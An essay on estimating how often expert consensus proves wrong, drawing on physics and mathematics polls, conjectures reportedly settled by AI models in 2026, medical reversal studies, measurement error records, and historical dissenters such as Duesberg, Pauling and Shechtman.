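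Lee Smolin argued in *The Trouble with Physics* (2006) that string theorists controlled so many jobs that young physicists risked their careers by working on anything else. Peter Woit complained in *Not Even Wrong* (2006) that string theory allows so many possible universes that it predicts nothing. Sabine Hossenfelder argued in *Lost in Math* (2018) that physicists had mistaken beauty, including naturalness, for evidence. String theorists such as Joseph Polchinski answered that people had joined the field because its ideas kept producing results, including mathematical tools that are useful elsewhere in physics. They added that critics were free to produce something better.

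Both sides may be right about why people joined. As in Akerlof and Michaillat's model, a school that controls hiring can keep its position whether or not its theory is true, so its size is poor evidence for the theory. But the black hole calculation is correct no matter how the physicists who did it got their jobs. An outsider should give string theory credit for such results and very little more for how many people work on it.

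### What physicists say in polls

That number is also smaller than the theory's reputation suggests. *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (Chen, Halper and Afshordi, 2025) polled a conference in August 2024 and got replies from 85 of the 151 participants. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) put similar questions to readers of *Physics Magazine* and members of the American Physical Society from July to September 2025, and 1,675 people answered.

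| View | Conference, 2024 | Magazine, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| "Big Bang" means a hot, dense early state, whether or not time began then | 68% | 68% |
| Black holes preserve information about what falls in | 53% | 54% |
| Inflation, a burst of very fast expansion, explains why the early universe was so uniform | 44% | 51% |
| A cosmological constant drives the acceleration | 38% | 24% |
| String theory is the best candidate for quantum gravity | 21% | 19% |

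The magazine's poll was open to anyone who found it, so the percentages may not be typical of physicists. They also depend on the wording of the question. The one on quantum gravity had more options than the others, and 29 percent of the magazine's respondents had no opinion. Among those who chose a quantum theory of gravity, 45 percent chose strings, compared with about half at the conference. The same answers could therefore reasonably be summarised as "hardly anyone backs string theory" or "it is by far the favourite".

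Answers to different questions were also correlated. If the magazine's respondents had answered each question independently, about 96 would have chosen both string theory and the view that information escapes in a black hole's radiation. The actual number was 172. This may be reasonable, since string theory gives grounds for the second view, but agreement on the two questions shouldn't count as two separate pieces of evidence.

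The equations of quantum mechanics have passed every test, but researchers still disagree widely about what they describe. *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?* (Gibney, 2025) reports this disagreement from a 2025 *Nature* poll. Of the 15,582 people contacted, 1,101 (7 percent) replied, according to Gizmodo. The Copenhagen interpretation, on which measuring a particle puts it into a definite state, came first with 36 percent. Another 17 percent thought the theory describes our information and not reality, and 15 percent favoured many worlds, in which every possible outcome happens, The Debrief reported. The low response rate is a concern, although Afshordi and colleagues found nearly the same figure for Copenhagen.

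Only 24 percent of the physicists polled were confident that their chosen interpretation was correct, according to Slashdot's *Physicists Disagree Wildly on What Quantum Mechanics Says About Reality* (2025). This caution is appropriate because the main interpretations mostly predict the same results. It suggests that physicists as a whole become less confident when tests are out of reach, though the other two polls asked what people favoured and not how sure they were.

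Specialists may be less cautious than the profession as a whole. In the early 1980s, theories uniting three of the fundamental forces predicted that protons decay, and many specialists were confident that an experiment then under way would detect this. In 1983 the experimenters announced that they had found no decays, and enthusiasm for the theories faded. Dawid and Wells write that the theorists had badly underestimated the uncertainty in their calculations. After the measurements of 1991, specialists regained confidence in the theories, which now predicted a longer lifetime for the proton. The predictions now cover such a wide range that even if the next generation of detectors found no decay, the theories would lose little support. Someone deciding how far to trust such specialists should ask them, before the next experiment, which result would make them less confident.

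## Mathematical conjectures before and after their proofs

Mathematicians sometimes get a final answer to a question they have argued about for decades, while physicists may wait centuries for a test of string theory. A conjecture is an exact statement that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Specialists form opinions about whether it is true, a few of them answer polls, and a proof may later show who was right. Because the statement is exact, those who were wrong have little room for the excuses that Tetlock's political experts made.

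In 2026 AI systems settled hundreds of conjectures within a few months, and a program called Lean checked many of the proofs step by step. Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that experts must still confirm that the statement Lean checked is the one they meant.

### Polls on P versus NP

Whether P equals NP, the most famous question in computer science, is still open. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class for which it can quickly check a proposed solution. A computer can quickly check a completed sudoku, for instance, but may not be able to complete one quickly. If P ≠ NP, there are problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly but cannot find quickly. In *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column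 100*, Gasarch reports three polls of theorists.

| Poll | Replies | P ≠ NP | P = NP | P ≠ NP among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 61 | 9 | 87% |
| 2012 | 152 | 126 | 12 | 91% |
| 2019 | 124 | 109 | 15 | 88% |

Support appears to have risen from 61 to 88 percent, but it hardly changed among those who took a side. The percentage rose because fewer people said they didn't know, with 22 saying so in 2002 and only one in 2012. The 2019 poll used an online form with fixed answers, which probably pushed any remaining doubters to choose. Gasarch thinks the field has matured, but notes that it had made little or no progress on the question since 2012. An outsider would have been mistaken to treat the rising percentage as new evidence.

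In 2018 the complexity theorist Ryan Williams published his personal probabilities for a list of open questions. Seto's *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* reproduces them. Williams gave P ≠ NP only 80 percent. According to a passage quoted on Computer Science Stack Exchange, he did not consider the numbers rigorous and cared more about how the problems compared with each other.

Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, replied in *NP is Hard* (Computational Complexity, 2018) that a 20 percent chance of P = NP was nearly 20 percentage points too high. He objected that people who argue from past surprises ignore the vast majority of theorems that came out as expected. He added that the big surprises in complexity theory had come early, and that since the early 1990s some proofs had been surprising but no theorems had.

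### How mathematicians argue for a conjecture

In *What if they are all wrong?*, Pak (2020) describes the usual argument for a conjecture as close to circular. Mathematicians show that the conjecture holds in some special cases and that it would imply other conjectures, which they believe because those also hold in special cases. Pak asks whether a long list of consequences should instead make us suspect that the conjecture is too strong to be true.

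Probability theory partly supports this suspicion, since a conjecture can't be more probable than anything it implies. Suppose a conjecture has a 30 percent chance of being true and implies a second one that has a 60 percent chance. If someone proves the second, the probability of the first rises to 30/60, or 50 percent. Until then, the implication doesn't make the first more probable, however attractive the second is. Barak (2012), in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, uses much the same standard, counting a conjecture's consequence as evidence for it when people have verified that consequence independently.

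### The conjectures settled in 2026

Nobody polled mathematicians on most of the questions below, so the middle column is necessarily rough and relies on what specialists wrote or assumed in their work.

| Statement | Earlier opinion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Nearly all believed it | Proved |
| L = BPL: random choices don't help a computer with very little memory | Almost no doubt | Proved |
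| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits quantum speed-ups | Most believed it | Proved |
| Unique Games Conjecture | Divided | Proved |
| Unitary synthesis: the right lookup table makes any quantum operation fast | Most disbelieved it | Proved |
| Erdős's unit distance conjecture | Most believed it | Refuted |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Widely assumed | Refuted |
| Jacobian conjecture | No settled view | Refuted in three or more dimensions |
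| Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | No settled view | Refuted |

The opinions on L = BPL and unitary synthesis come from *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), and those on the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture come from *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026).

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, says that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Computers had checked more than ten trillion of them without finding an exception, but number theorists knew that such checks can mislead. In every case anyone has calculated, there are fewer primes below a given number than a standard formula estimates, yet J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the count sometimes exceeds the estimate. This probably first happens near 10³¹⁶. Littlewood also thought the Riemann hypothesis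 was false, while most number theorists thought it was true. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof in November 2026, found with the company's AI model Claude, and *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Lean community has verified it. If the proof is correct, the majority was right.

Specialists had been better at judging whether the hypothesis was true than at judging how it could be proved. In October an OpenAI model proved a weaker version, which excludes zeros from a quarter of the strip where they could have been. Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that this had seemed "complete science fiction". *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) quotes the number theorist Frank Calegari, who wrote that no one had imagined proving the weaker version without also proving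 the full hypothesis.

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is about the difficulty of finding even approximate solutions to certain puzzles. Each puzzle is a list of equations, each linking two unknowns so that the value of one fixes the other. In some lists 99 percent of the equations can hold at once, and in others no more than 1 percent can. The conjecture implies that if the unknowns can take enough different values, no fast algorithm can always tell the two kinds of list apart, unless P = NP.

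Barak reported in 2012 that there was no consensus on the conjecture, and guessed that it was false. The examples that earlier algorithms failed on had all turned out to be easy for a newer method called sum-of-squares. But Barak listed results that would raise confidence in the conjecture, such as examples that sum-of-squares fails on too. Outsiders would have needed a similar list from the proton-decay theorists to know how to interpret the next experiment. A partial result in 2018 shifted some opinions. One commenter on Fortnow's post wrote that it had moved them from "agnostic" to "almost certainly true". Aaronson recalls that many theorists still had doubts, although Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, never did. OpenAI released a proof in October 2026.

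Erdős conjectured in 1946 that among n points on a flat surface, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. An OpenAI model refuted this in May 2026 by finding arrangements with more such pairs than the conjecture allows. A week later, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, human researchers adapted the technique and disproved another major conjecture. Mathematicians who all lack the same technique will tend to make the same mistakes on problems where it matters, so their agreement on one conjecture was not independent of their agreement on the other.

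The Jacobian conjecture is the claim that if a map built from polynomials changes volumes by the same non-zero factor everywhere, another polynomial map reverses it. It stood from 1939 until July 2026, when an AI model found a counterexample. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the result had already been verified by the time the mathematician Kevin Buzzard woke up the next morning. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026) notes that the counterexample is extremely quick to check but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. The counterexample is three-dimensional and can be extended to any higher dimension by adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged, but it doesn't settle the two-dimensional case.

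In December another OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). The model constructed spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. Topologists had been proposing candidates for such spaces since the 1970s, so the disproof overturned no consensus.

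Like physicists, mathematicians have treated elegance as evidence. In Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026), Gasarch describes how a "pretty" formula can make a method look like the best possible. In 2019 two mathematicians found a way to multiply n-digit numbers in about n log n steps, which seemed a natural limit. OpenAI's model then reduced this to a less elegant formula, n(log n)^(1−κ), where κ was at first 2⁻⁸². Others have since raised κ to about 1/21,000. Gasarch is still inclined to think that the new record for multiplying n-by-n grids of numbers, n^2.25 steps, may be optimal, partly because 2.25 is a pretty number.

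### Counting proofs and counterexamples

OpenAI's October release covered 372 open problems. Leech and colleagues count 78 of the results, or 21 percent, as counterexamples. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the previous decade.

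The figure of about a fifth doesn't measure how often mathematicians are wrong about their conjectures. A counterexample can confirm what most experts suspected, or answer a question on which they had no opinion. Erdős left more than a thousand problems, many of them phrased as questions. Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* lists 336 as proved and 139 as disproved by October 2026. That makes 29 percent of these results negative, but a negative answer to a question need not contradict anyone. Conversely, a general proof can contradict the majority view, as the one on unitary synthesis did. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted by a new algorithm, not by a counterexample in the usual sense.

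The settled problems are also a selected sample. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and more than 90 percent remained unsolved. Suppose that each problem was a conjecture and that a counterexample was the only way to refute it. If 400 of the 4,000 were false, the October figures would mean that the model refuted 78 of them, about one in five, and proved 294 of the 3,600 true ones, about one in twelve. If 1,600 were false, it would have refuted about one in twenty of the false ones and proved about one in eight of the true ones. The count of 78 is therefore consistent with either 10 or 40 percent of the conjectures being false.

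Some of Gasarch's respondents recognised this kind of selection. The 2019 poll asked people who believed P ≠ NP to imagine hearing that someone had settled the question, without hearing the answer. Of the 89 who replied, 17 said they would switch to P = NP. A single clever algorithm could suddenly prove P = NP, whereas a proof of P ≠ NP has to rule out every possible algorithm, and most people thought such a proof was a long way off. For someone who reasons this way, news that a problem has been solved is evidence about the answer.

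Neglect also affects which problems enter the sample. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list of Erdős's problems, hoped that modern methods would solve many of the obscure ones and leave a core of difficult ones, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). If that happened, the first answers would come disproportionately from problems that few experts had thought hard about.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

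The hypothesis concerns a problem called 3-SAT. Given n variables that can each be true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve three of them, such as "A is true or B is false or C is true", the task is to decide whether some choice of values meets every condition. Trying all the choices takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that there is a number c greater than zero such that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Some algorithms could still be faster than trying every choice, but all would take exponential time. The strong form of the hypothesis adds that c approaches 1 as the number of variables in each condition grows, so no algorithm can do much better than trying every choice.

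Experts had been surer of the original hypothesis than of the strong form. Williams had given the original 70 percent and the strong form 25 percent. In the course notes *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting*, Beame (2024) called exponential hardness a reasonable conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP. Many researchers used the hypothesis as an assumption, which they could do without believing it, as some eighteenth-century scientists did with caloric.

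In October 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm that refutes both forms. Fortnow gives its running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, it is:

2^(O(n × log log n / √(log n)))

The O stands for a constant multiplier. If we set it to 1 and take logarithms to base 2, the exponent for 65,536 variables is n × 4/4, which is no better than trying every possibility. For 2⁶⁴ variables it is three quarters of n, and for 2²⁵⁶ variables, a 78-digit number, it is half of n. But the fraction keeps shrinking towards zero, so for any positive c the algorithm needs fewer than 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough, which makes the hypothesis false.

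The actual algorithm becomes useful only on even larger inputs. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's own parameters that the algorithm tries every choice on all inputs with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (the conditions on the list). That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store an input that large. Programmers who took the hypothesis to mean that they should expect the worst cases of 3-SAT to be hopeless have no reason yet to change their programs. Later algorithms might be faster, as happened with multiplication, so this practical belief still rests on the same evidence as before.

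Theorists lost more, because they had used the hypothesis to show that many other problems are hard. One example is finding k people in a group of n who all know each other. Trial and error takes about nᵏ steps, and under the hypothesis no method is essentially faster. Fortnow points out that such conclusions may still be true, but they all lost this support on the same day. The new algorithm doesn't come close to proving P = NP, and it doesn't improve on existing methods for problems such as planning the shortest route through a set of cities.

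The outcome slightly favours Williams's caution over Fortnow's view that the age of big surprises was over. Williams had also given L ≠ RL only a 5 percent chance, and the proof of L = BPL refutes it. But the strong form implies the original hypothesis, so a single algorithm settled both. That leaves two independent questions, which are far too few to measure anyone's calibration.

### Fields that never get proofs

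Computer scientists' evidence for the hypothesis was mostly that decades of work had produced no fast algorithm. This was good evidence about algorithms that people could find and run, but much weaker evidence about every possible algorithm on inputs of every size. An outsider in any field can put more trust in the version of a claim that the experts' experience bears on than in the general version. Jeffreys's calculations, for example, were good evidence against the forces Wegener proposed to explain continental drift, but a poor reason to reject drift itself.

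Kakaes reports that a language model also found a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere, which mathematicians had been trying to find or rule out since 1947. Like the Jacobian counterexample, the structure had existed all along. In Dawid's terms, the problem had been too hard for the searchers. When experts in another field argue that no one has found an exception or a rival theory, the weight of that argument depends on how well those same people have found such things when they did exist.

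Mathematicians also work daily with smaller statements that someone can prove, so they often learn when their intuition is wrong. Their record is therefore a poor guide to how well experts do without such feedback, as is the record of physicists who could test their theories.

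## Estimating how often an agreed view turns out wrong

People remember the rejection of continental drift because the experts were wrong. Hardly anyone writes about the many times when experts agreed and a later check showed they were right. A list of famous cases therefore can't supply a base rate, which here means the share of agreed views that turned out wrong. Estimating that share requires a sample collected by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on how the cases ended. Medicine and physics have the best samples, though even these need correcting.

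### Trials of established medical practices

*A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed ten years of one leading medical journal and found 363 articles that tested a practice doctors already used. In 146 of them (40 percent), the practice did no better than a lesser treatment, a result Prasad and colleagues call a reversal. Another 138 (38 percent) reaffirmed the practice, and the remaining 79 were inconclusive.

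Advisory Board's *Mayo Clinic 146 common practices we should reconsider* (2013) reported this as a finding that about 40 percent of current medical practices may be ineffective. But researchers seldom get money for a large trial of something nobody doubts, so the practices they test are probably worse than average. If an ineffective practice is three times as likely as an effective one to be tested, the odds that a practice is ineffective are three times as high among tested practices as among all practices. Dividing the odds by 3 lowers the estimated share of ineffective practices from 40 percent to about 18 percent.

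Two later reviews found lower rates. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, covered 1,644 randomised trials of established practices. They counted 24 percent of these as reversals, after excluding 19 apparent reversals that systematic reviews had contradicted. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis of high-impact oncology journals* reports 64 reversals in 495 trials of established cancer care, or 13 percent.

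| Sample | Reversed | If ineffective practices are 3 times as likely to get a trial | If 10 times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| One journal, 2001–2010 | 40% | 18% | 6% |
| Three journals, 2003–2017 | 24% | 10% | 3% |
| Oncology journals, 2009–2018 | 13% | 5% | 1% |

Nobody has measured the factor in the last two columns, and it isn't the only source of error. Editors may prefer surprising results, which would inflate the rate. A trial can also miss a real benefit. Herrera-Perez and colleagues count breast cancer screening from age 40 as a reversal based on a single trial. Screened women in that trial had 17 percent fewer deaths from the disease, with a confidence interval from 34 percent fewer to 4 percent more. In 2024 the main US advisory panel went back to recommending regular screening from 40.

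Other distortions make the rate too low. According to *The reversal of cardiology practices*, only 11 percent of American heart guidelines rest on the top level of evidence, and 48 percent on the lowest, which is largely expert opinion. Most of that 48 percent has never been tested in a good trial, so any errors in it can't show up as reversals.

A practice can also become established without a consensus. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a practice as established if guidelines recommended it or if anyone demonstrably used it outside a trial. Some of their reversals contradicted an agreed view. For example, American and British obstetricians' colleges both supported immediate delivery when a woman's waters break a few weeks early, but babies turned out to get no more infections when doctors waited. But the list also includes fitness trackers for weight loss, which were popular without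 any expert consensus.

### Physical constants and their margins of error

Physicists publish a margin of error with each measurement, so later and more precise measurements show whether the earlier ones were as accurate as claimed. According to the blog Overcoming Bias, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff made this comparison in 1986 for 306 estimates of particle properties and found that 7 percent of the true values lay outside a range that should have missed only 2 percent. In seven smaller sets of estimates, the share of misses ranged from 7 to 57 percent, with a median of 14. When a commenter suggested that journals might favour aberrant results, the economist Robin Hanson, who runs the blog, replied that almost all studies of this kind get published.

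Better instruments don't seem to reduce overconfidence. *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models* (Shlyakhter, 1994) tracked successive measurements of how long a free neutron survives. The errors and the stated margins of error both shrank over the years, and physicists stayed about as overconfident as before.

Shlyakhter's method leaves out the worst failures. To exclude blunders, he dropped physical measurements that were off by more than ten times their stated uncertainty. He also dropped 47 of 182 official US energy forecasts made in 1983 for the year 1990. Those 47 missed by more than a hundred times the stated uncertainty, and he omitted them because the forecasting model's own uncertainty could not explain such large errors. Leaving them out may be sensible when fitting a curve, but an estimate of how often experts are badly wrong has to include them.

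In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) used a much larger sample of 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities and kept the outliers, including results that scientists later retracted. He compared pairs of measurements of the same quantity. If the stated uncertainties were right and errors followed a bell curve, about six pairs in ten million would differ by more than five times their combined uncertainty. The actual share was 2 percent in medicine, 2.4 percent in particle physics and 12 percent in studies where several laboratories measured the same thing.

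In those laboratory studies, nobody knew the expected answer or the other laboratories' results. Particle physicists usually know what earlier experiments found, and Bailey notes that this may influence them. They may therefore agree better partly because they check unexpected results more thoroughly than expected ones. The laboratories also varied in skill, which would widen the gap, but even national standards laboratories disagreed this badly in 6 percent of comparisons.

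These figures are better evidence of physicists' overconfidence than of the share of accepted physics that is false, because a value outside its stated margin can still be correct to several digits. When physicists were 98 percent sure of a range, they should have been about 93 percent sure for particle properties and 86 percent sure in the median smaller set. Shlyakhter recommends widening stated ranges by a safety factor based on a field's past errors. Fields with little feedback have few past errors on record, and there is no obvious reason to expect their experts to be less overconfident than physicists.

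### Forecasts of which studies will replicate

Social scientists have repeated batches of published experiments and asked other researchers to bet beforehand on which results would replicate. In 2021, Michael Gordon and colleagues pooled four such projects covering 103 findings, about half of which replicated. The betting markets put the chance of replication on the correct side of 50 percent for 73 percent of the 103 findings. Since the starting odds were roughly even, a market's prediction has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7.

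Researchers can evidently tell many shaky results from sound ones before anyone repeats the experiment. Some of the clues are in the papers themselves, since findings that barely reached statistical significance failed more often. But the replicators mostly chose experiments they could repeat quickly and cheaply. The bettors also knew they would learn the answer within months, so the 73 percent may overstate the accuracy of experts whose claims nobody is about to test. And they were judging single experiments, which few people would call a consensus, so the 50 percent failure rate is far too high for claims that a whole field has accepted after many studies.

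### Laudan's and Stanford's arguments from history

Some philosophers think the history of science shows a much higher error rate than any of these samples. In 1981 Larry Laudan argued that most theories scientists once accepted have turned out to be false, so today's theories probably will too. Hibbins's *Why we should trust scientific consensus* gives the usual examples, such as the ether and phlogiston, a substance that burning objects supposedly released.

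Hibbins replies that some of the failed theories never had the support that natural selection has now, and that others, such as the medical theory of the four humours, never faced comparable scrutiny. He would trust only an "active" consensus that has survived determined criticism, not a "passive" one that people share because nobody has examined it. The distinction is sound, but it is tempting to call a consensus passive because it failed. Hibbins admits that laypeople will find it hard to tell the two apart.

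Like any list of famous failures, Laudan's list doesn't count the successes. His argument also depends on what counts as one theory. Alai (2022), in *Second-Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science*, points out that "all swans are white" is false, because some Australian swans are black, but that it implies many true claims about swans elsewhere. Laplace used the caloric theory of heat to predict the speed of sound in air, and the prediction outlasted the theory because it didn't depend on heat being a fluid. Broad theories fail more often than the narrower claims inside them, so an estimate should use past claims of similar breadth to the one in question.

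Kyle Stanford pointed out in 2006 that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that fitted their evidence equally well and that later scientists accepted. He infers that today's scientists are probably missing alternatives too. His argument doesn't yield a percentage either, but it identifies the claims most at risk, which are those that experts accept mainly because they can think of no other. It has little force against the claim that smoking causes cancer, where the possible alternatives are few and researchers have tested them. It has much more force against a theory of quantum gravity.

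### Vickers's two criteria

In *What is future-proof science*, Vickers (2022) answers both philosophers with a rule for identifying claims that will last. At least 95 percent of the relevant scientists must be willing to call the claim an established fact without hedging, and their community must be large, international and diverse. He holds that no claim meeting both criteria has ever been overturned.

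Vickers's best evidence comes from cases where scientists clearly agreed before new instruments let them check. Chemists already held that the benzene molecule is a hexagonal ring, and biologists that DNA is a double helix, before microscopes could show either. In an essay for Durham University, Vickers argues that whenever scientists had a truly solid consensus and an instrument later let them look, the consensus was right. But these scientists already had plenty of indirect experimental results, so we can learn little from these cases about how experts do without any.

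An outsider could have applied the criteria to continental drift before the outcome was known. In 1930, they could have found respected geologists in Europe and South Africa who thought that continents move, so the view that continents are fixed failed the 95 percent test. Most historical claims are harder to judge because nobody polled the scientists. A historian who knows that a claim turned out wrong may also look harder for the 6 percent of scientists whose doubts would mean it never passed the test.

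The diversity criterion raises more problems. In his book, Vickers excludes nineteenth-century classical physics partly because about 99 percent of physicists were men. Few people in 1890 would have seen that as the reason to expect relativity to replace it. Mößner (2023), in *Science evaluation and future-proof science*, finds the criterion vague and asks whether, on this reading, scientists could have agreed on any facts before universities admitted women. If they could not, Vickers's record must exclude the successes of nineteenth-century science as well as its failures, and it covers only about a century instead of "the entire history of science".

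Even a perfect record leaves room for failure. Suppose a share p of the claims that meet the criteria will eventually fail. The chance that n independent claims all hold is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each agreed view independently has probability p of failing, the chance that n of them all hold is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so a run of n successes can't rule out failure rates below 3/n at 95 percent confidence. According to Alai, Vickers lists 30 claims or bodies of knowledge that met his criteria long ago. If one in ten such claims eventually failed, there would still be a 4 percent chance that all 30 had held so far. Ruling out failure rates above 1 percent would take about 300 cases without a failure.

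The number 30 is uncertain. Vickers chose examples that scientists still accept, so none of them could have been a failure. But he also looked for counterexamples elsewhere, and science has far more than 30 established facts. The claims also aren't fully independent. If their chances of failing had a correlation of 0.1, the formula for the effective number of experts would reduce the 30 cases to about 8, and the failure rate could be as high as a third.

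A claim that meets Vickers's criteria is still very probably true, mostly because scientists rarely reach such agreement without a mass of evidence. But few claims in fields with little experimental feedback come close to meeting them. No mathematician would call an unproved conjecture an established fact, and only about a fifth of the physicists in recent polls thought string theory was the best candidate for quantum gravity. Vickers offers his criteria as sufficient but not necessary, so his record gives no failure rate for a consensus of 80 or 90 percent.

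### Choosing reference classes and reporting a range

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a claim to supply a base rate, and every claim belongs to many such classes. In 1990, a critic of the advice on saturated fat could have compared it with earlier dietary advice, while a defender could have compared it with other agreed causes of heart disease, such as smoking, which had a much better record. It is safest to use two or three classes whose cases resemble the claim in how experts came to agree and what evidence they had, and to choose them before counting the failures. The failure rate for each class then needs a correction for selection, and the final estimate should be a range.

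The five histories can serve as one class. The years in the table run from the date of the claim or advice to the first strong answer.

| Claim | Breadth of agreement | Years to an answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continents stay in place | Most American geologists, but divided elsewhere | About 40 | False |
| Keeping the gold standard aids recovery | Orthodox advice, never unanimous | About 50 | False |
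| Eating less total fat prevents heart disease | Official US advice | 29 | No clear benefit |
| High-risk babies should avoid peanut | Official US advice | 15 | False |
| Gravitational waves exist | Disputed at first, nearly unanimous by the end | 99 | True |
| A Higgs field gives particles mass | Strong by the end | 48 | True |
| Colliders will soon find supersymmetry | 45% of one group of bettors | 16 | Not found |
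| Riemann hypothesis | Nearly all | 167 | True |
| Erdős's unit distance conjecture | Most | 80 | False |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Widely assumed | 27 | False |
| P ≠ NP | 88% in the latest poll | – | Open |

Six of the nine agreed views failed, leaving out supersymmetry, which had no majority, and P ≠ NP, which is unresolved. That rate is far too high to use as a base rate, because several of these cases are famous for their failure. If a failure is five times as likely as a success to get into such a table, the odds of failure fall from 2:1 to 2:5, and the rate falls to 29 percent. The three views that held had nearly everyone's support by the end, but for two of them that support had grown as results came in, so the broad agreement was partly an effect of feedback.

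Suppose a large majority of experts accepts a claim that nobody has tested directly. The trials in three medical journals, corrected by a factor of 3, suggest a 10 percent chance that the claim is wrong. The comparison of cohort studies with dietary trials suggested 15 percent for a fairly large apparent benefit and 45 percent for a small one. The histories gave 29 percent, so the range is roughly 10 to 45 percent. Readers who distrust the correction factors can vary them and see how much the range changes. All three classes also leave out unresolved claims, and experts may be wrong most often about those.

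This range already reflects the experts' agreement, because every case in it began with an accepted practice or finding. Multiplying the odds by a likelihood ratio for the consensus would count that agreement twice. A claim's place in the range should depend on what the reader knows about the field. The estimated chance of error should be near 10 percent if the experts reached the claim by separate routes and would probably have noticed a mistake by now, and near 45 percent or higher if they all rely on one argument that none of them can check.

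## Judging the dissenters

When a consensus has a 40 percent chance of being wrong, most of its critics can still be wrong too. Suppose half of that 40 percent belongs to explanations nobody has thought of yet, and ten dissenters with incompatible theories share the other half equally. Each of them then has a 2 percent chance of being right. If a reader loses more faith in the experts and raises the 40 percent to 60, each dissenter still gets only 3 percent. (This applies to dissenters with a theory of their own. Someone who merely denies the experts' claim is right whenever the claim is false.)

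### Three who were wrong and two who were right

The molecular biologist Peter Duesberg, known for his work on cancer-causing viruses, argued from 1987 that HIV is harmless. He blamed AIDS on recreational drugs and later also on AZT, the first HIV medicine. His doubts had some basis at first, since researchers could find the virus in only a small share of a patient's cells and could not explain how it destroyed the immune system. But people with haemophilia were already getting AIDS from blood products. In 1993 researchers in Vancouver reported on 715 gay men they had followed for more than eight years. All 136 cases of AIDS were among the 365 men with HIV, although many of the others used the same drugs. Duesberg objected that doctors now defined AIDS partly by the presence of HIV. The definition can't explain why counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that AIDS depletes, also fell only in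 the infected men. After 1993 an outsider had no good reason to treat his theory as an open question.

Linus Pauling had two Nobel Prizes when he began to promote large doses of vitamin C. In 1976 he and the surgeon Ewan Cameron reported that 100 dying cancer patients who took it lived more than four times as long as 1,000 similar patients in hospital records. They had not assigned the patients at random, a weakness that a careful reader could have seen at once. The Mayo Clinic then ran two randomised trials and found no benefit. Pauling objected that most patients in the first trial had already had chemotherapy. The second trial enrolled patients who had not had chemotherapy, and he objected that they had stopped taking the vitamin too soon.

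In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar of heavy water at room temperature. Their evidence was unexplained heat. Physicists pointed out that one watt of heat from the known reaction would come with nearly a trillion neutrons a second, enough to endanger anyone nearby, and the chemists had detected far fewer. Within six weeks, teams at Caltech and MIT had tried and failed to reproduce the result.

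In April 1982, the Israeli materials scientist Dan Shechtman found that electrons passing through an aluminium alloy made a pattern with tenfold symmetry, which no regularly repeating crystal can have. The head of his research group gave him a textbook and later asked him to leave the group. The textbook's theorem ruling out such symmetry was correct, but it covers only structures that repeat, and mathematicians already knew of tilings with fivefold order that never do. Shechtman had also looked for several normal crystals grown together, the obvious conventional explanation, and found none. Other laboratories quickly reproduced the pattern after he published it in 1984, and the dispute was then only about how to explain it. Pauling, this time on the orthodox side, defended the conventional explanation for the rest of his life. Shechtman won a Nobel Prize in 2011 for discovering quasicrystals.

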